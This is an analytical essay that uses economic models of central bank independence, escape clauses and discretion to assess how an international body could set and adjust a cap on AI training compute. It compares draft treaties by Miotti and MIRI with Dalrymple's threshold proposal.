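The best-known early test of whether central bank independence lowers inflation is *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, by Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992). It scored the central bank laws of 72 countries between 1950 and 1989 on 16 features, including the governor's term, the grounds for dismissal and the limits on lending to the government. Greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, such as Argentina, which changed its governor almost once a year, how often the governor left office predicted inflation better than the law did.

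Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988 in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). Germany and Switzerland scored 4 on their index of independence and had inflation of about 3 percent a year. New Zealand and Spain scored 1 and 1.5 and had about 8 percent. In a straight-line fit across all 16 countries, each extra point on the index is associated with about 1.6 percentage points less inflation. Alesina and Summers found no link between independence and the level or variability of growth and unemployment, so low inflation appeared to have no downside. This is hard to reconcile with Rogoff's model, in which a conservative banker achieves lower inflation but allows larger swings in output. Perhaps independent banks also caused fewer of those swings, by not stimulating the economy before elections.

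Both studies compare countries that differ in many other ways. Adam Posen argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* that banks and other financial firms were responsible for both the independence laws and the low inflation. Where the financial sector disliked inflation and had the political power to resist it, that sector obtained an independent central bank and then defended the bank's decisions. Once he allowed for this, the law itself explained little. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron similarly found in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (1997) that independence had no clear effect on inflation in 62 countries from 1973 to 1994, after they accounted for factors such as openness to trade and government debt.

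Posen's argument is bad news for a compute cap, because independent central banks had rich and well-organised supporters, while the richest and best-organised industry with an interest in a compute cap is the one it restricts. Companies too small ever to reach the cap might support it because it would hold back their larger rivals, but most of them also rent or build on the leading companies' models.

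Later indices cover many more countries and years. Davide Romelli's index scores 42 features of central bank law in 155 countries, going back to 1923. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez, in *More Effective Than We Thought* (2020), used another index for 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation. But Philipp Baumann, Michael Schomaker and Enzo Rossi (2021), who used statistical methods designed to separate cause from correlation, found no strong support for the claim that a long period of independence lowers inflation.

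Studies of political pressure are more consistent. Carola Binder found that about one central bank in ten faces such pressure in an average year, and that inflation is higher and more persistent where it occurs. Thomas Drechsel counted meetings and calls between American presidents and Federal Reserve officials, and used Richard Nixon's campaign for easy money before the 1972 election to identify pressure. He estimated that six months of pressure at half Nixon's level eventually raises prices by about 7 or 8 percent but does not raise output. The evidence as a whole suggests that preventing politicians from influencing interest rates helps, but that a statute may not be enough to prevent it.

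### McCallum's objection

Bennett McCallum's *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) had explained why a statute might fail. Walsh's contract removes the bank's temptation to inflate, but the government has to enforce the penalty. Once workers have agreed their wages, the government would also like the bank to inflate, so it has reason to waive the penalty. McCallum wrote that such contracts do not overcome the motive for inconsistency but "merely relocate it". In New Zealand, a mild example, inflation rose above the agreed range in the mid-1990s and the central bank's governor kept his job.

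He also disputed the assumption that a central bank without a binding commitment must inflate too much. He argued that average inflation and the response to shocks are separate choices, and that a bank can choose π = −bε/(a + b²) once it sees that chasing extra output is futile. If he is right, a cap-setting body could resist the temptation without a special contract, but so could a government.

Delegating the cap can still be useful even if it only moves the temptation, provided that taking the power back is slow, public and damaging to the government. In the capacity game, the government gains 4 by relaxing the cap after developers have built. It will leave the experts alone if overruling them would lose it more than 4 through delays, court cases and damaged trust. If rivalry with another country adds 8 to the gain, the loss has to exceed 12. Institutions that work well against domestic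 lobbying may therefore fail in an arms race.

### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

The United States is now testing how hard it is to take the power back. Governors of the Federal Reserve serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". On 20 August 2025 the head of the federal housing agency accused one governor, Lisa Cook, of mortgage fraud, and within days President Trump announced that he had fired her. No president had fired a governor in the Fed's 111 years. Cook denied the allegation and sued. She called the allegation a pretext for removing her over her views on interest rates, according to Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026).

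A district court blocked Cook's dismissal, and the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) left that order in force on 29 June by five votes to four. The majority ruled on the narrow ground that Trump had not given Cook proper notice of the evidence or a chance to answer it. But it also rejected the government's claim that courts may not review a president's reasons, and said that "cause" must meet a substantial threshold. Otherwise any alleged misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, and governors would have that in mind when voting.

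Trump promised "appropriate action immediately". The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed's Cook with fresh White House inquiry* reports that in October he set up a committee to investigate Cook and ordered a closed hearing at the White House. The hearing has since moved from 5 November to 14 December. EconoTimes' *Cook's Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026) reports that Cook will stay away unless the White House changes the panel and gives her time to study the evidence. Her lawsuit is back in the district court. As of 18 November 2026, she remains a governor.

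Trump had also pressured the bank's chairman, Jerome Powell. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of him over the cost of building renovations, then dropped it after a Republican senator threatened to block the nomination of Powell's successor, according to WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026). Powell has stayed as an ordinary governor, apparently to deny Trump another vacancy.

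So far the protections have held. Trump wants lower interest rates, but the bank raised them in September 2026 under a chairman he had appointed in May. McCallum was right that the motive would move to the government, but it has not led to a vacancy in fifteen months. However, the margin was one vote, and a lawful dismissal is still possible.

A new American compute agency could not count on the same protection. On the same day, in a case about the Federal Trade Commission, the Supreme Court overruled a 1935 precedent and held six to three that Congress could not protect that agency's members from dismissal without cause. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* describes both rulings. The Court treated the central bank as an exception because it follows in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which date from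 1791 and 1816. A compute agency has no such history, so a president could probably dismiss its members at will.

The Second Bank also shows the risk of a mandate that expires. President Jackson couldn't control the Bank, so in 1832 he vetoed the bill to extend its charter, and the country had no central bank for some eighty years. If a cap-setting body's mandate had an expiry date, its survival would likewise depend on the government in office at the time.

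A cap also needs to be updated while legal disputes are under way. If a dispute like Cook's stopped a compute body from lowering the cap for fifteen months while efficiency tripled each year, effective compute would rise almost fourfold. A statute could prevent this by keeping the cap on its last announced path whenever the body cannot act.

### Miotti's yearly conference

Two draft treaties show how international bodies might manage a compute cap. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) starts with a cap of 10^24 FLOP, called the Moratorium Threshold, and a lower Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP. Developers whose training runs fall between the two must show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and forecasts of dangerous capabilities. States also promise to ban human-level AI outright, report where large stocks of chips are, test plans for stopping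 a dangerous training run, and protect whistleblowers.

The parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. The treaty recognises that dangerous systems will need less compute as algorithms and prompting techniques improve, but it contains no formula or voting rule. If the conference works by consensus, as treaty conferences often do, one reluctant state can block a change to the cap. In the running example, an unchanged cap would let effective compute triple between meetings.

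The parties also undertake to negotiate "in good faith" to create an international agency that would take over adjusting both thresholds. The draft does not say who would appoint the agency's head, for how long, or who could dismiss that person. It does give the agency the task of researching how to control very powerful AI. The agency may lift the cap if it finds compelling evidence that "they are able to safely build" human-level AI and superintelligence. On the natural reading, "they" are the agency's own staff, who would be judging whether their own project was safe enough to go ahead. A central bank would not let the staff who want to run a new lending scheme also decide whether it is sound.

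Miotti's ban covers possession and use as well as training. On a literal reading, lowering the cap would therefore outlaw models that were legal when developers trained them. In the running example, a model trained at the cap on the first day would be illegal a year later, when the cap had fallen to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. This would make every cut far more disruptive for users and harder for the conference to agree on.

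### MIRI's Director-General

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's more detailed alternative. Its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, decides by consensus. The Council appoints the Director-General of a Coalition Technical Body for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall them at any time. The Technical Body may change the cap of 10^24 FLOP, the lower limit of 10^23 for further training of existing models, and the 10^22 threshold above which runs need approval. Any Council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions.

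In an emergency, the Director-General can change these numbers at once if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Efficiency that triples each year rises by about 9 percent in thirty days, so the Council can hesitate for that long without doing much harm. If one member refuses, however, the old cap returns. Article III does not specify whether the Director-General could then impose the same change again.

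According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, the Technical Body may test new models to update the thresholds, but the details stay secret unless the Director-General decides that releasing them would reduce the risk of human extinction. Fundamental changes need an amendment by consensus, and a conference reviews the agreement every three years. A state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice, compared with six months in Miotti's treaty.

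| | Federal Reserve governor | Miotti's agency | MIRI's Technical Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | President, with Senate approval | Left to negotiation | Executive Council |
| Term | 14 years | Left to negotiation | 4 years, renewable once |
| Removal | For cause only | Left to negotiation | Recall by the Council |
| Who can overrule decisions | Congress, by passing a law | Left to negotiation | Any Council member |
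| Budget | Outside congressional control | Left to negotiation | Set by the Council |

The Director-General has weak independence by central bank standards. On the scale used by Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, a four-year term scores 0.25 out of 1, and unconditional dismissal by the executive scores zero. A renewable term also gives the Director-General a reason to please the Council in the first four years. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve a single eight-year term.

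The consensus requirement helps the Director-General more than these scores indicate. Recall presumably needs the consent of both governments, so neither can dismiss the Director-General alone. At least while the two governments disagree, the Director-General is more secure than an American agency head whom the president can dismiss at will. But nothing in the draft prevents the governments from relaxing the cap if they both agree to.

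The veto over the cap is a bigger problem because it can keep the existing cap in place, and a fixed cap gets looser as training methods improve. In the running example, effective compute would be about five times its target after eighteen months of deadlock. Scher and colleagues partly address this by restricting new training methods, which would slow the loosening. They also require inspectors from both the United States and China to approve each declared run above 10^22 FLOP. A government that failed to get a lower cap could refuse to approve the largest runs, so in practice the stricter government would set the limit. It might act out of rivalry as easily as caution, which is a poor substitute for expert judgement, but its errors would usually be on the safe side.

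The Technical Body may also exempt whole fields, such as medicine and self-driving cars, and let developers in those fields train models above the cap under supervision. Companies are likely to lobby more over these exemptions than over the cap itself, since a company could gain more from a favourable definition of an exempt field than from a small rise in the cap.

### A record that outsiders can check

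Central banks keep their independence partly because anyone can check their record on inflation. A body that sets a compute cap would have no comparable record. MIRI says that nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence, and describes its own thresholds as a best guess. The cap is meant to prevent a catastrophe, but a year without one would not show that the cap was low enough, because most people would expect the same under a cap that was somewhat too high.

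Suppose that a good cap leaves a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe each year and a lax one leaves 1 percent, and that an outsider at first thinks each equally likely. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99 percent under the good cap and 90 percent under the lax one. After ten such years, the outsider should lower the chance that the cap is lax only from 50 percent to about 48 percent. A decade without a catastrophe is therefore almost no evidence of whether the officials did their job. A needlessly strict cap would look just as successful to everyone except the developers it held back.

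This also rules out the simple form of Walsh's contract, since there is no outcome to tie a penalty to. The body could still make a narrower promise that no model trained under the cap will outperform a reference model from the base year. It could also publish its yearly estimate of efficiency with a margin of error and let others compare the estimate with later data. Governments could then dismiss officials whose estimates were persistently too low. MIRI's rule of secrecy would prevent most of this. The test questions may have to stay secret, but the body could still publish the scores. Even if the body always kept its narrower promise, that would not show that the permitted level of effective compute was safe.

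Secrecy also raises the question of how far to trust officials who know more than everyone else. In *A Theory of Dynamic Inflation Targets*, Clayton and Schaab (2023) study a central bank with private information about the economy. They find that the government can let the bank change its own inflation target, as long as it does so one period in advance. If the bank can raise only next year's target, people will adjust before the change takes effect, so the bank gains nothing by surprising them and will raise the target only when its information justifies it.

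A cap-setting body with confidential test results is in much the same position, so the same reasoning supports a long delay before loosening the cap, but not before tightening it. Twelve months would be too short because it would still reward developers who had already built.

### Tucker's conditions for delegation

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy may properly give this much power to people whom voters cannot remove. Among his conditions are that the legislature can state the goal clearly, public preferences about it are settled, there is a real commitment problem, experts expect the tools to work, and the agency does not have to make big choices about who gains and who loses. There should also be outsiders who know enough to criticise the agency, and a legislature able to oversee it.

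A compute cap clearly meets the condition about commitment. The goal is clear if governments express it as a level of effective compute, but much less clear if they express it as "safety". Public preferences on AI are not settled, whereas most people disliked high inflation by the time their governments made central banks independent. Trump rejects a slowdown that the heads of some leading AI companies say they want, and one government's decision to delegate may look illegitimate to the next.

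Tucker's condition about winners and losers is also hard to meet. Any cap affects which companies and countries keep their lead, but if governments set the permitted level, they have made that choice and the experts only apply it. However, an official who decides that medical models may exceed the cap and legal models may not is making industrial policy. On Tucker's reasoning, governments should write the list of exemptions and leave the expert body to decide whether a given training run falls within it.

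Oversight is the weakest point internationally. Central bankers explain themselves to elected parliaments, but the Technical Body would at first answer to two governments, one of which does not face competitive elections. The Council can expand to include other states, but any state without a seat would have to obey the caps without a vote. MIRI's thirty-day limit does fit another of Tucker's principles, that the law should specify in advance what happens when an agency reaches the limits of its mandate in an emergency. It lets the Director-General act at once but soon returns the decision to governments.

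## Deciding how much judgement to allow

MIRI's draft combines a fixed rule with limited discretion by letting the Director-General change the cap for thirty days in an emergency. Flood and Isard (1989), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, argued for mixtures of this kind because some shocks are so rare that nobody has written a good rule for them, and waiting to work one out can do harm. Officials would follow a simple rule that outsiders can check, and use their judgement when something unusual happens. A new training method that made all earlier efficiency estimates useless would be such a shock.

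Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, model a central bank that announces the best long-run plan, then abandons it with the same probability in every period. A probability of zero is full commitment, and a probability of one is full discretion. At one in ten, a plan lasts ten periods on average. In their simple model, most of the gains from commitment come at fairly low levels of credibility. This is encouraging for a compute cap, since no government can promise never to change a law. But the central bank in the model is as likely to abandon its plan in quiet times as in a crisis, while the designer of a cap would want departures only when they are worthwhile.

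### The price of an override

Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) models departures from a rule that depend on events. The government appoints an official who minds inflation more than the public does, as in Rogoff's model, but can overrule that official if it accepts a fixed penalty. Designers can influence the size of the penalty, since a vote in parliament is harder to arrange than a private letter from a minister. This arrangement is an escape clause, which allows departure from a rule under stated conditions or for a stated penalty. Countries on the gold standard used one when they suspended the standard in wartime.

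The cost determines how large a shock must be before the government intervenes. Take the earlier figures (b = 1, k = 2, a = 0.5) and an official with w = 2. Let z be the inflation that would lift output all the way to the government's goal:

z = k + πe − ε.

The government would choose inflation of z/1.5 and suffer a loss of z²/6. The official chooses only z/3, which leaves the government with a loss of z²/4. Overruling the official therefore gains the government z²/4 − z²/6, or z²/12. If the override costs c, the government wants to use it when

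z²/12 > c, or z > √(12c).

Suppose people expect 1 percent inflation, so that z = 3 − ε. If the cost is 3, the government intervenes only when z exceeds 6, which takes a shock that cuts output by more than 3 percent. If the cost is 5.3, the shock has to cut output by more than 5 percent. If the cost is below 0.75, the government would want to intervene even in a normal year, and the official would have no real independence.

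In Lohmann's model the government never overrides the official, because the official anticipates an override and gives way just enough to prevent it. With an override cost of 3, this means keeping inflation no more than two percentage points below what the government wants.

| Shock to output (%) | Inflation the official prefers (%) | Inflation the government prefers (%) | Inflation the official sets (%) |
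|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| −3 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| −5 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| −8 | 3.7 | 7.3 | 5.3 |

A body that no government has ever overruled may therefore be truly independent, or it may simply have given way in time.

In the capacity game, an override cost of 5 is enough to stop the government from relaxing the cap after developers have built. The government would still relax it in a real emergency. If a pandemic made stronger models for drug design worth an extra 12, relaxing the cap would gain 16 − 10 = 6 even without spare capacity, which is more than the override cost. The drawback is that the government would also keep a cap that turned out to prevent no harm, because relaxing it would gain only 4.

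### Escape clauses that speculators can trigger

The table holds expected inflation at 1 percent, but people who foresee that the official will give way expect more. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, showed how much trouble this can cause. He studied the European Monetary System, whose members promised to keep their exchange rates fixed but could devalue at a political cost. In his model the government devalues when

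(α − γ)(φ + k + u)² > c.

Here φ is the depreciation people expect, k is the usual shortfall in employment, u is the current shock, and α − γ measures how much of the damage a devaluation would undo. If people expect a devaluation, workers ask for higher wages and unemployment rises. A smaller shock is then enough to make the government devalue, so the expectation can prove correct.

In one of Obstfeld's examples, the government devalues in 13.5 percent of periods under the best possible escape clause, and the loss is 1.9, compared with 2.2 under a permanently fixed rate. But the same political penalty for devaluing also allows a second outcome, in which the government devalues in about 45 percent of periods and the loss is 2.7. Another example has three outcomes, the worst of which is hardly better than full discretion. Where the temptation is small and the government is less inclined to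 accommodate expectations, there is only one outcome. In September 1992 speculators drove Britain and Italy out of the system's exchange-rate arrangement, though economists still disagree about how far the attack was self-fulfilling.

A heavy penalty for breaking an exchange-rate promise would deter speculators, but governments are reluctant to accept one. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) identify this penalty as a key reason policymakers avoid strong commitments in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*. Governments that foresee large shocks may therefore choose the weak commitments that speculators are most likely to test.

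Developers could test a compute cap in the same way. An override penalty of 5 is enough to protect the cap if spare capacity raises the benefit of relaxing it from 4 to 14. But if developers build twice as much spare capacity and the benefit reaches 24, the government's net gain from relaxing the cap is 14 before the penalty, so it will accept the penalty. Obstfeld considered penalties that vary with the circumstances, but thought they would require more knowledge of the economy than anyone has. For a compute cap, a waiting period before any loosening is a simpler remedy, because developers that have built more lose more while they wait.

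His model also has separate costs for raising and lowering the exchange rate. A compute cap should too, with a high cost for loosening it and little or none for tightening it.

### Freedom below a ceiling

Lohmann and Obstfeld assume that everyone can see the shock once it has happened. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, asked how much freedom to give a central bank that knows more than the public. Such a bank could claim every year that the economy needed help. In their main example, social welfare in each period is

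R = −½[(U + x − μ)² + (μ − θ)²].

Here μ is the inflation the bank chooses, and x is the inflation people expected when they agreed wages. U is normal unemployment, which surprise inflation reduces, so U also measures the bank's temptation to create surprise inflation. θ is the inflation rate that would suit current conditions. It averages zero, and only the bank can see it.

A bank left to itself chooses μ = (U + x + θ)/2. Because people expect this, inflation becomes U + θ/2. A bank that could bind itself would choose θ/2, which is the same response to events without the extra U. A fixed rule of zero inflation also avoids the extra U, but it does not respond to θ.

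Athey and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the best arrangement is a legal ceiling on inflation, with the bank free to choose any rate below it. Under those conditions, more elaborate systems, such as giving the bank more freedom after it has shown restraint, do no better. The ceiling should be lower when the bank is more tempted to inflate. Once U is as large in size as the most negative possible value of θ, the bank should have no freedom.

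Suppose θ is equally likely to take any value between −2 and 2. The ceiling is set correctly when the benefit of loosening it slightly in periods when it constrains the bank equals the harm from higher expected inflation. If q is the share of periods in which the ceiling binds, the solution satisfies U = q(1 + q), with a ceiling of 1 − q.

| Temptation (U) | Best ceiling on inflation (%) | Share of periods in which it binds | Average inflation with the ceiling (%) | Average inflation without it (%) |
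|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.79 | 21% | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 37% | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 62% | 0.24 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | all | 0 | 2 |

The ceiling limits the effect of temptation, but whenever the bank is below the ceiling, it still chooses more inflation than it would have promised in advance.

Athey and colleagues leave rare, exotic events out of this question because they think everyone agrees that those events require opt-outs. They also ask why society gives central banks so much more freedom than environmental regulators, who work within detailed legislation. A body that limits a dangerous activity by private companies resembles an environmental regulator more than a central bank, so the burden of proof seems to lie with those who want to give it wide discretion.

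### A body that may only go lower

The equivalent for compute is a ceiling on the cap that falls over time. Experts may set the cap anywhere up to that ceiling. The assumptions behind the result only partly apply to compute.

| Assumption in the model | Under a compute cap |
|---|---|
| The authority knows things the public does not | Holds if test results or companies' methods are confidential |
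| The authority is tempted in one direction only | Mostly holds, but companies with strong older models may want a low cap to hold back rivals |
| This period's shock has no bearing on the next | Fails, because efficiency gains last |
| Everyone knows how likely each shock is | Fails, because estimates of yearly efficiency growth run from 1.5-fold to 60-fold |
| The public gets no later evidence of what the authority knew | Fails if auditors can examine the test results afterwards |

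Because efficiency gains last, a ceiling fixed for ten years could end up far too high or too low. However, the model lets the ceiling vary with public information. Governments could therefore index it to published tests and let the experts set it lower if confidential evidence shows that companies have better methods than the tests suggest.

Later evidence that a body has used its judgement well may justify giving it more freedom. Athey and colleagues cite work by Christopher Sleet, who found that the best arrangement can depend on past behaviour if the public gets a sufficiently precise signal of what the central bank knew. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Waki, Dennis and Fujiwara, 2014) uses a model in which firms consider future inflation when they set prices. In that model, an inflation target that depended on past events could match the best possible arrangement,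 and the bank did not lose all discretion in the long run. AI developers also plan years ahead, so this model may be closer to their situation.

If companies have reason to lobby for a lower cap, the law also needs a floor. The original model doesn't need one because its central bank never wants too little inflation.

In the running example, if efficiency quadruples in the first year, the experts can set the cap below the ceiling and hit the target. If it only doubles, the right cap is 5 × 10^23 FLOP, but the experts cannot exceed the ceiling of 3.3 × 10^23, so effective compute is a third below its target. Three such years would leave it 70 percent below. Governments could correct this by changing the law, which is a slow and public process.

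The faster the ceiling falls, the less depends on the experts' judgement. Suppose the ceiling halves each year while efficiency triples. Experts who resist pressure can still set the right cap below it, but if they give in and set the cap at the ceiling, effective compute reaches 3.4 times its target after three years. A ceiling that fell to a third of its level each year would prevent this, but it would be too strict if efficiency grew more slowly. The model therefore implies that the ceiling can fall slowly if the experts have long, protected terms, but needs to fall quickly if ministers can dismiss them.

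### Constrained discretion

Many central banks have a public goal and some freedom in how they pursue it. New Zealand, Canada and Britain adopted inflation targets in the early 1990s, and many other countries followed. In *Inflation Targeting* (1997), Bernanke and Mishkin called this approach "constrained discretion" and saw it as a broad framework, not an ironclad rule of the kind Friedman wanted. An inflation target does not prescribe an interest rate, and a bank may take a couple of years to bring inflation back down after an oil shock. But the target still limits the bank's discretion, because it is public and anyone can see when the bank has missed it.

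In Britain, if inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the 2 percent target, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why and what the Bank plans to do about it. The letter carries no penalty, but an official who has to give reasons every few months will find it harder to drift from the goal unnoticed.

Bernanke took the idea with him to the Federal Reserve, which he later led. In *"Constrained discretion" and monetary policy* (2003), he discussed it in the context of the long dispute between supporters of rules and supporters of discretion. Mishkin returned to the idea in *Improving the use of discretion in monetary policy*, when Congress was considering a bill on policy rules for the Federal Reserve. He argued that the debate had been framed wrongly, because discretion can have features of a rule. In *Monetary Policy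 without Commitment*, Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues calculate that society is much worse off when a central bank lacks commitment than it is under inflation targeting. This result comes from a model, so it shows what targeting could achieve if central banks kept to it.

A compute body could have a similar duty to explain. It would have to give its reasons in public whenever its yearly estimate of efficiency differed from its forecast by more than, say, a quarter. It would also have to explain every decision to leave the cap unchanged, since the easiest way to loosen a cap is to leave it alone while efficiency improves.

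### The Federal Reserve's promise to wait

Inflation in the United States had been below 2 percent for most of the 2010s, and the Federal Reserve worried that people would come to expect it to stay there. In August 2020 it announced that it would aim for inflation that averaged 2 percent over time, so after a long period below 2 percent it would probably aim for a rate moderately above 2 percent for a while. It also said it would respond to "shortfalls" of employment from its maximum level, instead of "deviations" as before, so low unemployment alone would no longer be a reason to raise interest rates.

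The next month it made a more specific promise. It expected to keep rates near zero until employment had reached its maximum level, and until inflation had reached 2 percent and was on course to exceed that rate moderately for some time.

Annual consumer price inflation passed 2 percent in March 2021 and reached 5 percent in May and 7 percent in December. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, and inflation peaked at 9.1 percent that June.

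Gauti Eggertsson and Donald Kohn, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, argued in *The Inflation Surge of the 2020s* (2023) that the framework and the promises based on it contributed to the delay. The bank had given up its practice of acting before inflation rose, and its conditions guarded against too little inflation much better than against too much. The bank's December 2021 statement supports their argument, because officials said that inflation had exceeded 2 percent for some time but that they still expected to keep rates near zero until employment reached its maximum level.

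Defenders of the framework blame the forecasts. In December 2020, the typical Federal Reserve official expected inflation of only 1.8 percent in 2021, and for much of that year officials thought the rise in inflation would soon pass. Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard found in *What Caused the U.S. Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (2023) that energy prices, food prices and shortages caused most of the early surge, while the tight labour market mattered more later. The European Central Bank did not have the same framework and waited even longer to raise rates, until July 2022, but its own promise in 2021 not to raise them too early weakens the comparison.

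Bad forecasts probably explain most of the delay up to the autumn of 2021. They don't explain the delay in December well, because by then officials could see that inflation was high and were still waiting for employment to recover. The promise seems to have caused some months of the delay, but not the whole year.

In August 2025 the Federal Reserve dropped both the plan to make up for past low inflation and the reference to shortfalls. Powell, then its chairman, said the idea of a deliberate, moderate inflation overshoot had proved irrelevant. The bank could legally have changed its framework earlier, but it had scheduled a review about every five years, and officials did not want to break their word in between.

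The 2020 promise was the wrong kind for a compute cap because it made officials wait before tightening. A cap-setting body might, for instance, promise developers that it would not lower the cap until two separate studies had confirmed an efficiency gain. If the second study took a year and efficiency tripled in the meantime, the effective compute allowed under the cap would triple too.

### Dalrymple's rising thresholds

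In his 2023 Alignment Forum post *Compute Thresholds*, the AI researcher David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, proposed dividing the work between a schedule and a board of experts. The post proposes two limits. Above the lower one, the Frontier threshold, inspectors must oversee the training run. They test the model for dangerous capabilities during training and can pause the run, though the developer can appeal. The upper limit, the Horizon threshold, is a compute cap, because training above it is forbidden by default.

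Both thresholds rise slightly every day on a published schedule, because Dalrymple wanted to avoid the sudden jump in capabilities that might follow the end of a pause. When researchers discover a way to get more out of the same compute, the thresholds come down through a very fast but formal process that requires a vote by a neutral international board. A run above the Horizon threshold needs a supermajority of the board and the consent of every participating state.

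A new model's compute count includes the compute used to train earlier models it builds on and models that may have generated some of its training data, going back to September 2021. This closes much of the distillation loophole.

Governments and developers will mainly be tempted to loosen a cap, and Dalrymple gives them little chance to. The daily rise follows a schedule, so there is no yearly decision to lobby over. Any state can block an exception, whereas in MIRI's draft a single Council member can block a cut. The board uses its judgement mostly for tightening, which few people have a selfish reason to push too far.

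But the board can also give in by doing nothing. Dalrymple doesn't say how fast the thresholds should rise, so suppose the cap rises by 0.05 percent a day, or 20 percent a year. The table shows what happens if the board is deadlocked for three years.

| What the cap does without a vote | Effective compute after three years, if efficiency triples each year | If efficiency grows sixfold each year |
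|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 27 times its starting level | 216 times |
| Rises by 0.05 percent a day | 47 times | 373 times |
| Falls threefold each year, and the board may only go lower | unchanged | 8 times |

Even a diligent board would miss some of the gains, because much progress comes from improvements too small to be called discoveries. If these alone raise efficiency 1.7-fold each year, effective compute still roughly doubles annually, even if the board responds perfectly to everything larger.

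The people exercising judgement under Dalrymple's plan therefore have little reason to act badly but many reasons to do nothing. His fast vote would work better with a cap that falls by default. Capabilities could still rise gently. If governments want effective compute to grow by 20 percent a year and expect efficiency to triple annually, the cap should fall 2.5-fold each year. The board would then vote only on cuts beyond that.

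The voting rule also affects how often the board acts. Suppose nine experts vote independently, and each has a 60 percent chance of recognising a discovery that calls for a cut. The board will approve the cut about 97 percent of the time if three votes are enough, 73 percent if it needs a majority of five, and 48 percent if it needs a supermajority of six. Suppose each expert also has a 20 percent chance of seeing a discovery where there is none. The board would then make a needless cut about 26 percent of the time under the three-vote rule and 2 percent under the five-vote rule. Real experts would read the same test results and tend to make the same mistakes, so the differences between the rules would be smaller. A board could still let any three members lower the cap immediately, with the old cap returning after a month unless a majority confirmed the cut.

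## Setting a safety margin when errors cannot be undone

Both a fixed decline schedule and a review body need a level of effective compute to aim for. Planners could aim for the highest level that governments consider safe, or somewhat below it in case efficiency grows faster than they expect. Standard models of monetary policy, which favour aiming straight at the target, assume that a miss does equal harm in either direction and that the central bank can correct it later, but neither assumption suits a compute cap.

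### Why central banks need no margin

The inflation-bias model and similar models measure loss as the square of the distance between inflation and its target. If the target is 2 percent, inflation of 1 or 3 percent produces a loss of one unit, and inflation of 4 percent produces a loss of four. Small misses therefore matter little. A central bank that lets inflation rise too far can also usually bring it back down within a couple of years.

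Suppose the bank aims m points below its target, and unforeseen events then move inflation by a random amount with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The expected loss is

m² + σ².

The bank can't change σ², so the best m is zero, however uncertain the outlook. Economists call this certainty equivalence. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, gives the conditions for it: a quadratic loss, a linear economy and a policymaker who knows how that economy works.

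If a compute cap met those conditions, planners would use their best estimate of efficiency growth and add no safety margin. Giving developers twice the intended effective compute would then be exactly as bad as giving them half.

### A loss that jumps

Supporters of a cap usually believe that a model above some level of effective compute could cause a catastrophe, and that more compute below that level is mostly useful. If planners aim for exactly that level and their errors are symmetric, they have an even chance of exceeding it.

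Suppose forecast errors for annual efficiency growth follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of 2. Planners who expect efficiency to triple then think there is about a two-thirds chance that it will grow between 1.5-fold and 6-fold. To have a 95 percent chance of staying below the limit, they need a margin of 1.645 standard deviations:

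10^(1.645 × 0.3) ≈ 3.1.

If 10^24 FLOP is the limit in the base year, the cap has to start at about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP and fall by a factor of three over the year.

The margin needs to be larger if nobody reviews the cap for two years. If the planners have misjudged the growth rate, the second year repeats the first year's error, so the standard deviation doubles to 0.6 and the margin becomes 10^(1.645 × 0.6), or about 9.7. If each year's error is independent of the last, the errors partly cancel, and a margin of 5 is enough.

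| Time between reviews | Margin if the error persists | Starting cap if the error persists (FLOP) | Margin if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 7.5 × 10^23 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 5.7 × 10^23 | 2.2 |
| 1 year | 3.1 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 3.1 |
| 2 years | 9.7 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 5.0 |
| 3 years | 30 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 7.2 |

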